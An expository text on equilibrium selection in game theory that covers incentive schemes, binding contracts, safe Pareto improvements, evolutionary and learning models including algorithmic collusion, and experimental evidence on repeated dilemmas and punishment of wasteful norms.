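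With two people, a success bonus of 2 is just enough to make each work if the other does, because working raises the chance of success from 1/2 to 1. If the other shirks, working raises it only from 1/4 to 1/2, so both shirking is also an equilibrium. To remove that equilibrium, the employer can raise one person's bonus to just over 4. That person will work regardless, and the other will then work for just over 2.

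Guaranteeing that both people work costs about 6 in total with unequal bonuses, or 8 with equal ones. A scheme that only allows both to work costs 4. With three people, the guarantee requires bonuses of about 2, 4 and 8, for a total of 14, compared with 6 for a scheme that only allows everyone to work. With ten people, the guarantee costs about 2,046, compared with 20.

*Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter 2024) sets out the general result, which Winter first published in 2004. The cheapest scheme that guarantees effort pays each worker a different amount, even when all are identical, if and only if each additional worker raises the chance of success by more than the previous one. Equal bonuses can be enough if the last worker adds no more than any earlier one. If effort costs differ, workers with lower costs should get larger bonuses relative to their costs.

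### Contracts between the players

The players can also do without a sponsor by paying each other. In the simplest version, each promises the other a payment for cooperating. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showing that such one-sided promises will not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs in the running dilemma are a borderline case, but the promises fail if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 3.5 instead of 3.

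Suppose each player promises 1.6 to the other for cooperating. If both promises stand, cooperating is best for each, and they get 2 each. But player 1 can make a different promise before they play:

- if player 1 cooperates, player 1 will return the 1.6;
- if player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates, player 1 will pay player 2 1.01.

Player 1 now does better by defecting whatever player 2 does. Player 2 does better by cooperating, which brings 1.01 instead of 1. Player 1 ends up with 2.49, more than the 2 from mutual cooperation, and so has a reason to undermine the original arrangement.

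A contract that takes effect only if both players accept it prevents this, because neither can rewrite the terms alone. Suppose the contract in the original dilemma makes anyone who defects against a cooperator pay the cooperator 1.5.

| With the contract in force | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Player 1 defects | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

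Cooperation is now best whatever the other player does, and nobody has to pay anything. But if the players decide at the same time whether to accept the contract, each can reject it because they expect the other to, and both then defect.

They can avoid this by signing one after the other. Once player 1 has signed, player 2 gets 2 by signing and 1 by refusing. Player 1 can foresee this, and so signs. Refusing and defecting whatever happens is still a Nash equilibrium, but it is no longer subgame perfect, because player 2 would not refuse a contract that player 1 had signed.

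This assumes that the contract's terms are fixed. If player 1 writes the contract and player 2 can only accept or reject it, player 1 can add a clause that makes player 2 pay 0.99 to player 1 when both cooperate, and raise the penalty for defecting to 2.5. Both still do best by cooperating, but player 1 gets 2.99 and player 2 gets 1.01. Player 2 accepts because they would get only 1 by rejecting the contract. The total payoff is as high as possible, but player 1 takes almost all of the gain from the contract.

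Tewolde and colleagues describe the same trade-off in work by Andreas Haupt and co-authors (2024). Some forms of contract exclude every inefficient subgame perfect equilibrium, but the outcomes can be very unequal. Haupt and co-authors' result requires a wide enough choice of contracts, a game in which everyone can observe the full state of play, and enforceable payments that are worth as much to the recipient as to the payer. Tewolde and colleagues note that payments are often not worth the same to both, for example when someone gives up an object of sentimental value.

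### Improving whichever equilibrium occurs

Players who cannot agree on an equilibrium can sometimes still make all of them less harmful. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer first published this idea in 2021, in their work on safe Pareto improvements. They consider players who delegate a game to representatives without knowing how the representatives will play it. A safe Pareto improvement changes the representatives' instructions so that no player is worse off than under the original instructions, however the representatives would have played.

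Suppose two representatives negotiate, and each can demand or yield. The table shows one side's payoffs, and the other side's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Other demands | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | −4 | 3 |
| Yield | 1 | 2 |

In two equilibria, one side demands and the other yields. In a third, each representative demands with probability 1/6, and each side's average payoff is about 1.83. Now suppose the players agree that if both representatives demand, they will go to arbitration, which gives each side −1, instead of fighting, which gives each −4. They tell the representatives to negotiate as if a clash still meant −4. The agreement changes payoffs only when both representatives demand, and then both sides are better off. In the third equilibrium, each side's average payoff rises to about 1.92.

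The instruction to ignore the change is essential. If the representatives respond to the true payoffs, each demands with probability 1/3 in the corresponding equilibrium, because a clash does less damage. The average payoff falls to about 1.67, so making clashes less damaging has left both sides worse off.

A safe improvement does not affect equilibrium selection. If one representative would have demanded and the other yielded, the players still get 3 and 1. The method also depends on the representatives treating the new game like the old one. The players may have several safe improvements to choose from, each favouring a different side.

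In the prisoner's dilemma, a safe improvement could in principle remove the entire loss. If the players are sure that their representatives will both defect, they can agree to cooperate themselves whenever both representatives choose defection. Each then gets 2 instead of 1. But the agreement has to bind both players, since each would rather defect while the other keeps to it. The agreement is therefore another conditional commitment, and if each player expects the other to reject it, both rejecting it is an equilibrium.

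## Which equilibria do learning and evolution favour in theory?

Equilibrium analysis does not explain why players would expect each other to accept or reject an agreement. Models of learning and evolution offer one explanation. Players in these models try strategies, switch to the ones that earn more and sometimes make mistakes, rather than working out an equilibrium in advance. The theorist then calculates where the population ends up.

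### The starting share decides

In replicator dynamics, the simplest of these models, the share of a population using a strategy grows when the strategy earns more than the population's average payoff and shrinks when it earns less. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that common reinforcement learning rules follow the same equation when each learning step is very small. The model can therefore describe individuals who learn as well as populations that evolve.

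Suppose everyone in a large population either uses grim trigger or always defects, and random pairs play the repeated dilemma at δ = 0.8. If a share x of the population uses grim trigger, the average totals are

- grim trigger: 10x + 4(1 − x) = 4 + 6x
- always defect: 7x + 5(1 − x) = 5 + 2x

The share x then changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 1),

which is negative when x is below 1/4 and positive when it is above. If 20% of the population starts with grim trigger, those players earn 5.2 and the defectors earn 5.4, so grim trigger dies out. If 30% start with it, they earn 5.8 against 5.6, and grim trigger takes over. The first population ends up with 5 per person and the second with 10, although they play the same game and are equally patient. The dividing share is the (1 − δ)/δ threshold from the discussion of risk dominance, because a random partner uses grim trigger with probability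 x.

Cooperation is less secure than this suggests once a third strategy, unconditional cooperation, is added. When everyone cooperates, unconditional cooperators earn exactly as much as grim-trigger players, so their share can drift upwards. A rare defector gets 7 from a grim-trigger player but 15 from an unconditional cooperator. Once more than 3/8 of the population cooperates unconditionally, defectors earn more on average than the 10 that cooperators earn, and can spread.

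### Counting mistakes

Replicator dynamics contains no chance events, so a population that reaches an equilibrium of this kind stays there. Two papers add rare mistakes, so the population can leave it. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population in which some players may switch strategies at random in any period. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) models players who respond to an incomplete record of past play and occasionally choose wrongly.

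When people sometimes make mistakes, a population can leave any equilibrium, so we can compare equilibria by how much time it spends in each. An outcome is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as mistakes become vanishingly rare.

The standard example is the stag hunt. Hunting hare pays 3 whatever the partner does. Hunting stag pays 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 1 if not. If a share x of the group hunts stag, hunting stag pays 1 + 3x on average, which is more than 3 only when x is above 2/3.

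Suppose each of ten hunters sees what all ten did in the last round and chooses the better option, but does the opposite by mistake with probability e. We can find the stochastically stable outcome in four steps.

1. Find where the group would stay without mistakes. It would stay with everyone hunting stag or with everyone hunting hare.
2. Count the fewest mistakes that would dislodge each. If everyone hunts stag, four mistakes are enough, because six stag hunters out of ten are too few to make stag worthwhile. If everyone hunts hare, it takes seven.
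3. Compare the probabilities. When e is small, four mistakes in one round have a probability of about 210e⁴ and seven have a probability of about 120e⁷. At e = 1%, the group gives up stag about once in 500,000 rounds and gives up hare about once in 860 billion.
4. Let e approach zero. The group's time on stag relative to its time on hare is about 4e³/7, which also approaches zero.

So only hare is stochastically stable, even though everyone would be better off hunting stag. At e = 1%, the group intends to hunt stag in only about one in 1.7 million rounds. Mailath and colleagues showed that in games like this one, with two players and two strategies, rare mistakes select the risk-dominant equilibrium.

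Young's theorem extends the method to games with more equilibria. Each equilibrium has a set of routes that leads to it from all the others with the fewest mistakes in total. The equilibrium for which this total is lowest is stochastically stable.

The same way of counting mistakes works for the repeated dilemma if a mistake means choosing the wrong strategy for a whole repeated game. At δ = 0.6, the dividing share is 2/3, as in the stag hunt. Among ten players, four mistakes are enough to end cooperation and seven are needed to start it, so the population mostly defects. At δ = 0.8, the dividing share is 1/4. Three mistakes are then enough to start cooperation and eight are needed to end it, so cooperation is stochastically stable.

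Garrido-Merchán calculates what happens when just two players face the same stag hunt and use log-linear learning. One player at a time reconsiders and chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × payoff), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718…. A higher β means less noise.

| β | Both hunt stag | Both hunt hare | One hunts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.259 | 0.427 | 0.314 |
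| 2 | 0.115 | 0.853 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | Almost 0 |

In the last row, the players spend almost all their time in the equilibrium worth 3 rather than the one worth 4. But they also make very few mistakes. At β = 10, someone whose partner hunts stag chooses hare only about once in 22,000 decisions.

The result also depends on the payoffs. Noise leads to the worse equilibrium in the original game only because that equilibrium is also the safer, risk-dominant one. If a lone stag hunter got 2.5 instead of 1, stag would be both the risk-dominant choice and the better one, and the same learners at β = 10 would hunt stag together 99.3% of the time.

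### How long is the long run?

Stochastic stability describes an average over unlimited time. A group that starts by hunting stag may keep doing so for a very long time.

| Hunters | Mistake rate | Average rounds before leaving stag | Average rounds before leaving hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 78 | 110,000 |
| 10 | 1% | 500,000 | 860 billion |
| 100 | 1% | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 5 × 10¹⁰⁷ |

If the hundred hunters played one round per second, they would almost certainly still be hunting stag after 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, about the present age of the universe. Their behaviour therefore depends on where they started rather than on the long-run prediction. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) credits Glenn Ellison with noting in 1993 how long switches between equilibria can take. Rarer mistakes make the long-run prediction sharper but also increase the time it takes to come true.

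The wait can be much shorter if people respond only to their neighbours. Suppose the hundred hunters stand in a circle and each responds to the two people next to them. Someone with one neighbour hunting hare faces a stag share of 1/2, which is below 2/3, so they choose hare next. If two adjacent hunters choose hare by mistake, both therefore keep choosing it, and the people on either side join them. Hare spreads to the whole circle in about 49 rounds. With a 1% mistake rate, some adjacent pair makes this mistake about once in 100 rounds.

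Stag cannot spread in the same way, because a stag hunter at the edge of a cluster switches to hare when one neighbour hunts it. But in the repeated dilemma at δ = 0.8, cooperation can spread around the circle, because one cooperating neighbour out of two exceeds the required share of 1/4. Small neighbourhoods therefore speed up the move to the risk-dominant equilibrium, whether or not it is the better one.

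### Different mistakes, different winners

Whether learning favours the safer equilibrium depends on the learning rule. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) reports that players arranged on a circle who usually choose the best reply settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium, while some imitation rules favour the payoff-dominant one.

Imitation can favour the better equilibrium because people copy success even when it came from luck. Suppose the ten hunters meet in random pairs, and then everyone adopts whichever option earned more on average in that round. If all hunt hare and two try stag by mistake, those two may happen to meet. They then earn 4 while everyone else earns 3, so the whole group switches to stag. Leaving stag takes at least three mistakes, because two hare hunters can't bring the average for stag below 3. Since stag takes more mistakes to leave than to reach,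 it is now stochastically stable.

The payoff-dominant equilibrium's advantage depends on players being luckily matched, which matters less in a large population. *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players* finds that a randomly matched population can move from the payoff-dominant equilibrium to the risk-dominant one as the number of players grows.

Attitudes to risk also affect which equilibrium is selected. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) replaces the average payoff in these models with a measure that also reflects risk, which changes how hard each equilibrium is to leave. In the stag hunt, players who judge each option by the average of e^payoff give extra weight to good results. They hunt stag if they expect just over a third of the others to do so, compared with two thirds when players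 use the average payoff, and stag becomes stochastically stable. Players who minimise the average of e^(−payoff) hunt stag only if they expect at least about 91% of the others to do so.

Perhaps the most damaging objection to selection by rare mistakes is that people may not be equally careless in both equilibria, as the count of four against seven assumes. Suppose the ten hunters make mistakes 1% of the time when they intend to hunt hare but only 0.01% of the time when they intend to hunt stag, because they have more to lose. Four mistakes at the lower rate are rarer than seven at the higher one, so the group intends to hunt stag about 98% of the time. James Bergin and Barton Lipman proved more generally in 1996 that, with suitable mistake rates, any outcome that is stable without mistakes can be the one that survives. *Coalitional stochastic stability* calls this result a kind of folk theorem.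 Predicting which outcome survives therefore requires a theory of when people make mistakes or experiment.

### Learners who explore when they are dissatisfied

Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, supply one such theory for games with a single round, which the same players repeat in order to learn. Their players experiment less when they are doing well. The algorithm works in long blocks of rounds called epochs:

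1. Each player has a belief about the others' strategies and plays a nearly optimal reply to it throughout the epoch.
2. At the end, each player may test whether the others' actions fit this belief.
3. A player whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random.
4. A player whose belief passes usually keeps it, but still draws a new one with probability ξ^f(u). Here ξ is a small number between 0 and 1, u is the payoff the player expects, and f is an increasing function that the designer chooses. The value f(u) is the player's transformed payoff.

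Suppose ξ is 0.01 and f leaves payoffs unchanged. A player who expects a payoff of 3 explores after one in a million passed tests, and one who expects 4 does so after one in 100 million.

One player's exploration can be enough to break up an equilibrium. If the new belief makes that player act differently, the others' beliefs fail their tests, so they draw new beliefs too. The group can then reach any equilibrium, so the number of mistakes that separates two equilibria no longer matters. How long an equilibrium lasts depends on the player most likely to explore, who is the one with the lowest transformed payoff.

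Yang and Wu prove that as ξ approaches zero, the players spend nearly all their time in approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest transformed payoff. These equilibria are approximate because replies are slightly random and the test tolerates small errors in beliefs.

In Yang and Wu's version of the stag hunt, a lone stag hunter gets 0. Hunting stag pays off only if the partner does so with probability above 3/4, so selecting an equilibrium by counting mistakes would favour hare even more strongly than before. Yet Yang and Wu's learners end up hunting stag, because the lowest payoff is 4 in that equilibrium and 3 in the others. Garrido-Merchán writes that the gap between the two equilibria closes only with a device for selecting between them. Yang and Wu's exploration rule is such a device, and it works without communication between the players.

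The function f also affects who benefits. In another example from Yang and Wu, two people want to spend the evening together. Going to the opera gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 1, football gives them 1 and 2, and both get 0 if they go to different places. If both use the same f, opera and football are equally stable. If player 2 subtracts 0.1 from every payoff before deciding whether to explore, the lowest transformed payoff is 0.9 at the opera and 1 at football. Only football then remains stable, so player 2 gains by being harder to satisfy. If player 1 also subtracts 0.1, the two outcomes are equally stable again.

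A difference this small is decisive only when exploration is extremely rare. If the pair is equally likely to land on either outcome after a break-up, they spend about 61% of their settled time at football when ξ = 0.01 and about 80% when ξ = 0.000001.

### Memory and collusion

In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, Yang and Wu's learners can settle only on mutual defection, the game's only equilibrium. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, extend the algorithm to repeated games with many equilibria, in which players condition their actions on a fixed number of recent rounds. In the dilemma used as the running example, the lowest average payoff any player receives is 1 under mutual defection, 1.2 under the lopsided arrangement and 2 under equal cooperation. If equal cooperation is an equilibrium and all players use the same f, the learners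 favour it over the other two.

They would also leave the hundred thermostats at 99 degrees very quickly. If f is a tenth of the number of degrees below 100 and ξ is 0.01, each prisoner explores after about 63% of passed tests at 99 degrees, but after only one in 100 trillion at 30 degrees.

Wang and Wu prove that a longer memory never reduces the lowest transformed payoff in the selected equilibria. Players can ignore the extra round, so every equilibrium available with a shorter memory is still available. A longer memory can also create new equilibria, because players can punish for longer and then stop.

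Players with a two-round memory can follow the rule "defect if exactly one of us defected in either of the last two rounds, and otherwise cooperate". This rule deters defection at δ = 0.8 and earns an average of about 1.95 per round with a 1% error rate, compared with 1.01 for a one-round version of grim trigger. But generous tit for tat, which needs only one round of memory, averages 1.97, so a longer memory doesn't always help.

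Wang and Wu then apply the algorithm to Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. The table compares the single-round equilibrium with an agreement to share the monopoly profit. The buyers' surplus is what the goods are worth to buyers minus what they pay.

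| | Single-round equilibrium | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Output per firm | 4 | 3 |
| Price | 4 | 6 |
| Profit per firm | 16 | 18 |
| Buyers' surplus | 32 | 18 |

Collusion has the same structure as cooperation in the dilemma. If one firm produces 3, the other can raise its profit to 20.25 by producing 4.5, a gain of 2.25. Each round of punishment at the competitive output then lowers its profit by 2. Two rounds therefore deter this deviation if δ is above about 0.67.

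Competing in every round is also an equilibrium, but the learners in Wang and Wu's model do not keep playing it. Wang and Wu prove that if firms are patient, remember enough rounds and observe each other's output accurately enough, learning parameters can be chosen so that every stochastically stable outcome is collusive. Even the least profitable firm then earns more than the lowest profit any firm would earn under competition. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the most they could earn by all producing the same amount, which in this example is the monopoly profit.

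No firm needs instructions to maximise joint profit. Each firm explores more when its own profit is low, so competition breaks up more often than collusion. (Simulations of a simpler method, Q-learning, have also produced collusion.)

In the example, collusion raises the firms' combined profit by 4 and lowers the buyers' surplus by 14. The buyers' loss does not affect the learning rule because the buyers are not players in the game. For the same reason, the competitive outcome is technically the bad equilibrium. A rule that reliably finds the best equilibrium for the players is desirable only if that equilibrium does not harm anyone outside the game.

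The theorem does not show that real pricing software will collude in this way. Wang and Wu acknowledge that their algorithm needs a model of the game, and that firms have to coordinate their epochs and restart the game repeatedly to collect data. The number of possible histories also grows quickly with the number of rounds. If two firms each have 13 output levels, one round has 169 possible outcomes, so there are 28,561 possible histories of two rounds and about 4.8 million of three.

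### How could punishers get started?

Starting shares also matter in evolutionary models of punishment. Boyd and Richerson's moralists are stable only after they have become common.

In the earlier example of a group of 50, a person who adopts the behaviour loses 10, and each penalty takes 2 from the target and 1 from the punisher. If k members adopt the behaviour and punish everyone who doesn't, and the rest do neither, then each punisher loses 10 + (50 − k) and each of the others loses 2k, leaving aside the benefit that everyone shares. Punishers therefore do better only if k is more than 20. Even then, second-order free riders, who adopt the behaviour but don't punish, do better than punishers while there is anyone to punish, unless people are also punished for failing to punish.

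*Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* identifies two ways to overcome this barrier in earlier research: freedom to stay out of the joint project and competition between groups.

Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, showed that the freedom to stay out of a joint project can help punishers become established, whereas defectors prevail when participation is compulsory. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* explains that staying out must give a higher payoff than joining a project to which nobody contributes, but a lower payoff than joining one to which most people contribute.

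A small example shows how the option helps. Five people at a time may join a project. Each participant can contribute 1, and the project triples the total and divides it equally among participants. Anyone who stays out gets 1.

- If everyone joins and nobody contributes, each gets 0. Staying out pays 1, so people leave.
- Once most people stay out, two contributors who meet in a project gain 2 each, so contributing can spread. A defector can't easily exploit such small projects, because each contributor in a pair gets back 1.5 of every 1 they put in.
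- When all five contribute, each gains 2, but a defector would gain 2.4. Defection can now spread, and the cycle starts again.

Punishers can break this cycle. If the people who rebuild the project also punish, and each penalty lowers its target's payoff by 1, a defector among four punishers gets 2.4 − 4 = −1.6. The punishers don't have to invade a population of active defectors, because people who stay out have already replaced the defectors.

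Models of this kind usually allowed only contributors to punish. In 2011, David Rand and Martin Nowak also allowed antisocial punishment, in which people punish those who contributed as much as they did or more. Natural selection then no longer favoured cooperation in these voluntary projects.

In the example, contributing can no longer spread once those who stay out can punish contributors. If two people contribute and each of the other three penalises both of them by 1, each contributor ends up with 2 − 3 = −1 instead of the 1 they could get by staying out. While there are no contributors, being ready to punish them doesn't lower anyone's payoff, so nothing prevents this readiness from becoming common. This explanation is consistent with Julián García and Arne Traulsen's 2012 finding that selection could still favour cooperation if defectors could punish contributors but people who stayed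 out could not.

The model in García and Traulsen (2019), *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, includes every possible punishment strategy. Coordinated punishment of defectors can emerge from individual interactions, but antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limits how long it lasts, and antisocial punishers can also coordinate. Assuming that only cooperators punish therefore partly determines in advance which equilibrium is selected.

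The outcome also depends on how people provide the resources for punishment. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour, 2021) adds a second stage in which these resources are themselves a public good. In this model, costly punishment evolves and promotes cooperation without optional participation or any other mechanism that favours cooperation.

Competition between groups can also select an equilibrium. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* argues that such competition is necessary to select beneficial norms, because punishment within a group can stabilise food taboos, clothing customs and harmful practices just as well. This competition can work without groups fighting or dying out. Suppose one group punishes people who neglect its irrigation channel, another punishes people who refuse to carry stones up a hill, and the first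 becomes richer. If people move to the richer group and follow its rules, the irrigation norm spreads. A norm that made a group rich by harming outsiders could spread in the same way.

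## Which outcomes do people reach when they can punish?

Models of learning and evolution predict different outcomes depending on where players start, what mistakes they make and whom they punish. Experimenters can observe all three by paying people to play the games. In repeated dilemmas, most people cooperate only when cooperating requires little trust in their partner. When people can pay to fine one another, they often contribute more to joint projects, including projects that waste money, which can leave them poorer.

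### Cooperation in repeated dilemmas

Experimenters create a game with no known end by using a computer to continue play after each round with probability δ.

In their 2011 experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette had 266 students play between 23 and 77 repeated dilemmas each, with a randomly chosen partner for every new game. A player who defected alone got 50 points, one who cooperated alone got 12, and players who both defected got 25 each. The experimenters varied δ and the payoff from mutual cooperation. The third column of the table gives the confidence needed, which is how likely the partner must be to use grim trigger rather than always defect for cooperating to earn more than defecting.

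| δ | Payoff from mutual cooperation | Confidence needed | Cooperation in first rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 19% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 26% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 85% |

Cooperation is an equilibrium in five of the six versions, but the cooperation rate in those five ranges from 19% to 85%. Tests based on renegotiation don't explain the differences, because mutual cooperation passes most of them in all five. Risk dominance explains the differences better. It favours cooperation when the confidence needed is below 50%, as in the last three rows, which have the highest cooperation rates.

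The gap in cooperation grew as people gained experience. Where cooperation was risk-dominant, it rose from 47% in games that began in the first ten rounds of a session to 71% in games that began about a hundred rounds later. Where it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, it fell from 31% to 22%, and where it was not an equilibrium, it fell from 29% to 6%. Even so, cooperation ended lower than it began in three of the nine sessions in which it was risk-dominant.

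*Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) tested the two thresholds against each other. When only one threshold implied that a change in the game should affect cooperation, people's behaviour followed the stricter threshold, which corresponds to risk dominance. One of the games was equivalent to the running dilemma at δ = 3/4, except that a lone cooperator got −7 instead of 0. That change leaves grim trigger an equilibrium but raises the confidence needed from 33% to 80%, and very few people cooperated.

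In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants in total. The table shows how many people cooperated in the first round of their seventh repeated game.

| Condition | Cooperation if it holds | Cooperation if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 49% | 14% |
| Cooperation is risk-dominant | 56% | 16% |

When both are used as yes-or-no tests, risk dominance therefore predicts cooperation only slightly better than the equilibrium condition. How confident a player must be that the other will cooperate predicts it better. In two games with δ = 7/8, cooperation was risk-dominant, but one required a confidence of only 5% and the other 35%. In the first, 86% of people cooperated, and in the second about a third did.

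People also needed practice before δ made much difference. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation from 49% to 62% in the first repeated game, but from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth. This explains why early experiments, in which people played only one repeated game, found weak effects.

People learn partly about how cooperative the others are. Someone whose last partner opened with cooperation is 12 percentage points more likely to open with it in the next game, usually against a different person. A few early encounters could therefore determine whether a group near the dividing line ends up cooperating, as in the models where the starting share determines the outcome.

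Some people defect even when enough others cooperate that they would earn more by cooperating too. The survey reports estimated strategies for 22 people who played a game equivalent to the running dilemma at δ = 3/4. About 40% used tit for tat, 21% used grim trigger, 30% always defected, and 9% used a version of tit for tat that opens with defection. Against that mix, tit for tat earns a total of about 6.2 and always defecting about 5.2.

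Tit for tat was common in most of the experiments, even though it is not subgame perfect. Win-stay lose-shift was rare. People seem to choose simple strategies that punish defection, without checking whether each threat would be worth carrying out.

Dal Bó and Fréchette's participants played anonymously through computers and could not discuss their plans. In *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, Andres (2024) derives a separate critical discount factor for players who can talk before they play.

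### Will people enforce a wasteful norm?

In theory, punishment can sustain a wasteful custom as well as a useful one. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 232 students in groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, every member received 30 units and could put up to 20 of them into a shared fund.

Each unit contributed to the wasteful fund paid 0.2 to every member, so the contributor lost 0.8, the other three members gained 0.6 in total, and the group lost 0.2. In a neutral version, each unit paid 0.25 to every member, so contributions only redistributed money. In half the groups, members could also pay 1 unit to take 3 from someone else after seeing everyone's contributions.

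| Average contribution per person and round | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Wasteful fund | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| Neutral fund | 1.6 | 5.6 |

Punishment raised contributions to the wasteful fund almost fivefold, but only to 17% of the maximum. That is far from the theoretical extreme in which everyone complies fully with a harmful rule. Many people contributed very little, some contributed a lot, and relatively few were in between.

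Abbink and colleagues report that people in the wasteful game earned 10.8 units less over the 20 rounds when they could punish. This matches the loss from the extra contributions alone, since people contributed 2.7 more units a round and lost 0.2 units on each. The loss is small compared with the 600 units that each person received.

The fines did more damage, lowering earnings by about 39 units per person over the first 19 rounds. Groups with the wasteful fund assigned an average of 39 penalty points in those rounds, and each point destroyed 4 units, including the punisher's payment. A few very punitive groups account for much of this, since the median group assigned only 12 points.

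Self-interest can explain some of these fines, but not all. A person who pays 1 unit to fine someone gets it back only if the target then contributes at least 5 units more, because each unit contributed returns 0.2 to the person who paid for the fine. That might happen early in the game, but a fine in the last round can never recover its cost. People mostly mentioned fairness or raising contributions when asked why they had fined others, and hardly anyone mentioned revenge.

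People might have made up respectable reasons afterwards, so Abbink and colleagues ran a second experiment. They asked 115 new participants to read the instructions for the wasteful game and rate how socially appropriate each contribution would be. Participants could earn a bonus by choosing the most common rating, so they had a reason to report what they thought others believed rather than their own opinion.

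More than half of participants rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, although it was best for the group. On average, participants considered contributions above 5 units appropriate and those below 5 inappropriate. They did so even when the instructions did not mention punishment, so the threat of a fine did not create the norm.

However, punishment may have helped to preserve it. Some participants saw the record of a real group's first 19 rounds before giving their ratings. Among those who saw groups with punishment, participants who saw more punishment condemned zero contributions more strongly.

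Abbink and colleagues doubt whether this is a social norm in the strict sense. People follow a social norm only if enough others accept it too, so there can be one equilibrium in which most people comply and another in which hardly anyone does. A person with a moral commitment to generosity would contribute regardless of what others thought. The ratings can't distinguish the two, and Abbink and colleagues suspect that both played a part, with committed people setting an example that others felt obliged to follow.

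Whether people follow a norm or a moral commitment matters for equilibrium selection. A group could abandon a norm once its members expected one another to stop following it, but people with a moral commitment would go on contributing, and perhaps punishing, after everyone else had stopped.

People in the experiment may have applied a familiar norm in a setting where it did harm. Contributing to the wasteful fund still helps the other three members at the contributor's expense, so it looks like ordinary generosity. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people will enforce arbitrary rules.

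Bone, Silva and Raihani (2014), in *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties*, found that people punished defection rather than departures from what most of the group did. In their online experiment, 210 observers each watched four people play a public goods game, in which contributing cost the contributor money but benefited the group. An observer could pay a fixed 5 cents to fine as many of the four as they liked. Observers punished 36% of defectors both when defection was typical and when it was unusual. They punished only 1% to 2% of cooperators, even when just one person in the group had cooperated. But these observers had no stake in the game, and group members may have other reasons to punish.

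### Rewards for taking part in waste

Kamijo, Kira and Nitta (2020), in *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions*, repeated the wasteful game but let members keep the same labels throughout, which made it easier to build relationships. Abbink and colleagues had reshuffled the labels every round. Some groups could also reward members, paying 4 units to give someone 12, while a fine cost 4 units and took away 12.

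| Options after each round | Average contribution | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 29.2 |
| Punishment | 5.4 | 25.9 |
| Reward | 7.2 | 40.6 |
| Both | 10.8 | 36.6 |

Rewards significantly increased contributions, but punishment didn't. With only eight or nine groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of punishment, so it does not refute Abbink and colleagues' result. Punishment lowered payoffs whether or not rewards were available.

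Participants might have contributed because they didn't realise that the fund wasted money. Kamijo and colleagues therefore ran a second study in which some participants had to calculate the group's loss before playing. Without rewards or fines, these participants contributed an average of 0.4 units, compared with 4.7 for those who had not done the calculation. With both rewards and fines, they still contributed 9.3 units, compared with 14.0 for the others.

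Kamijo and colleagues conclude that people contribute to earn rewards later. If all four members reward one another, each gains 24 units a round, while contributing the full 20 units to the fund lowers each member's payoff by only 4. The group would earn the most by keeping the rewards and contributing nothing to the fund. But members gave more rewards to people who contributed more, so someone who stopped contributing alone risked losing rewards. Withholding rewards therefore also works as enforcement, and a group that uses it to sustain a wasteful custom can still be better off than one with no rewards.

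### When people can take revenge

Abbink and colleagues prevented revenge by not telling participants who had fined them. In *I Dare You to Punish Me* (2012), Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues let every participant see who had punished whom, to find out whether feuds would develop.

Their experiment had 96 students, who each started with €20 and played three periods in groups of four, with new groups each time. In each period, each person first decided whether to put €1 into a project. The experimenters multiplied the total by 1.6 and divided it equally among the four. Five rounds of punishment followed, in which a person could spend up to €1 on fining each of the others. Every 10 cents spent cost the target 30 cents.

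Fehl and colleagues counted a vendetta whenever one person punished another, the target punished back, and the first person then punished again. They found 71 vendettas, or about one per group in each period. The average vendetta lasted almost four of the five rounds, and nearly half ended only because the rounds ran out.

Vendettas were less likely when the first fine seemed deserved. When a contributor fined a non-contributor, a vendetta followed 23% of the time, compared with about half the time after other fines, such as when one contributor fined another. Later in the sequence, people responded more to the last fine they had received than to what anyone had contributed. This resembles a feud between tit-for-tat players, except that each side paid extra to hurt the other.

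Some participants waited to fine others until nobody could retaliate. After the first period, participants could guess when the punishment rounds would end, and in each later period about one in ten imposed large fines in the last round.

People involved in vendettas finished with an average of €10.44, compared with €17.05 for those who were never in one. Yet the share of people who contributed rose from 48% in the first period to 66% in the second and 72% in the third.

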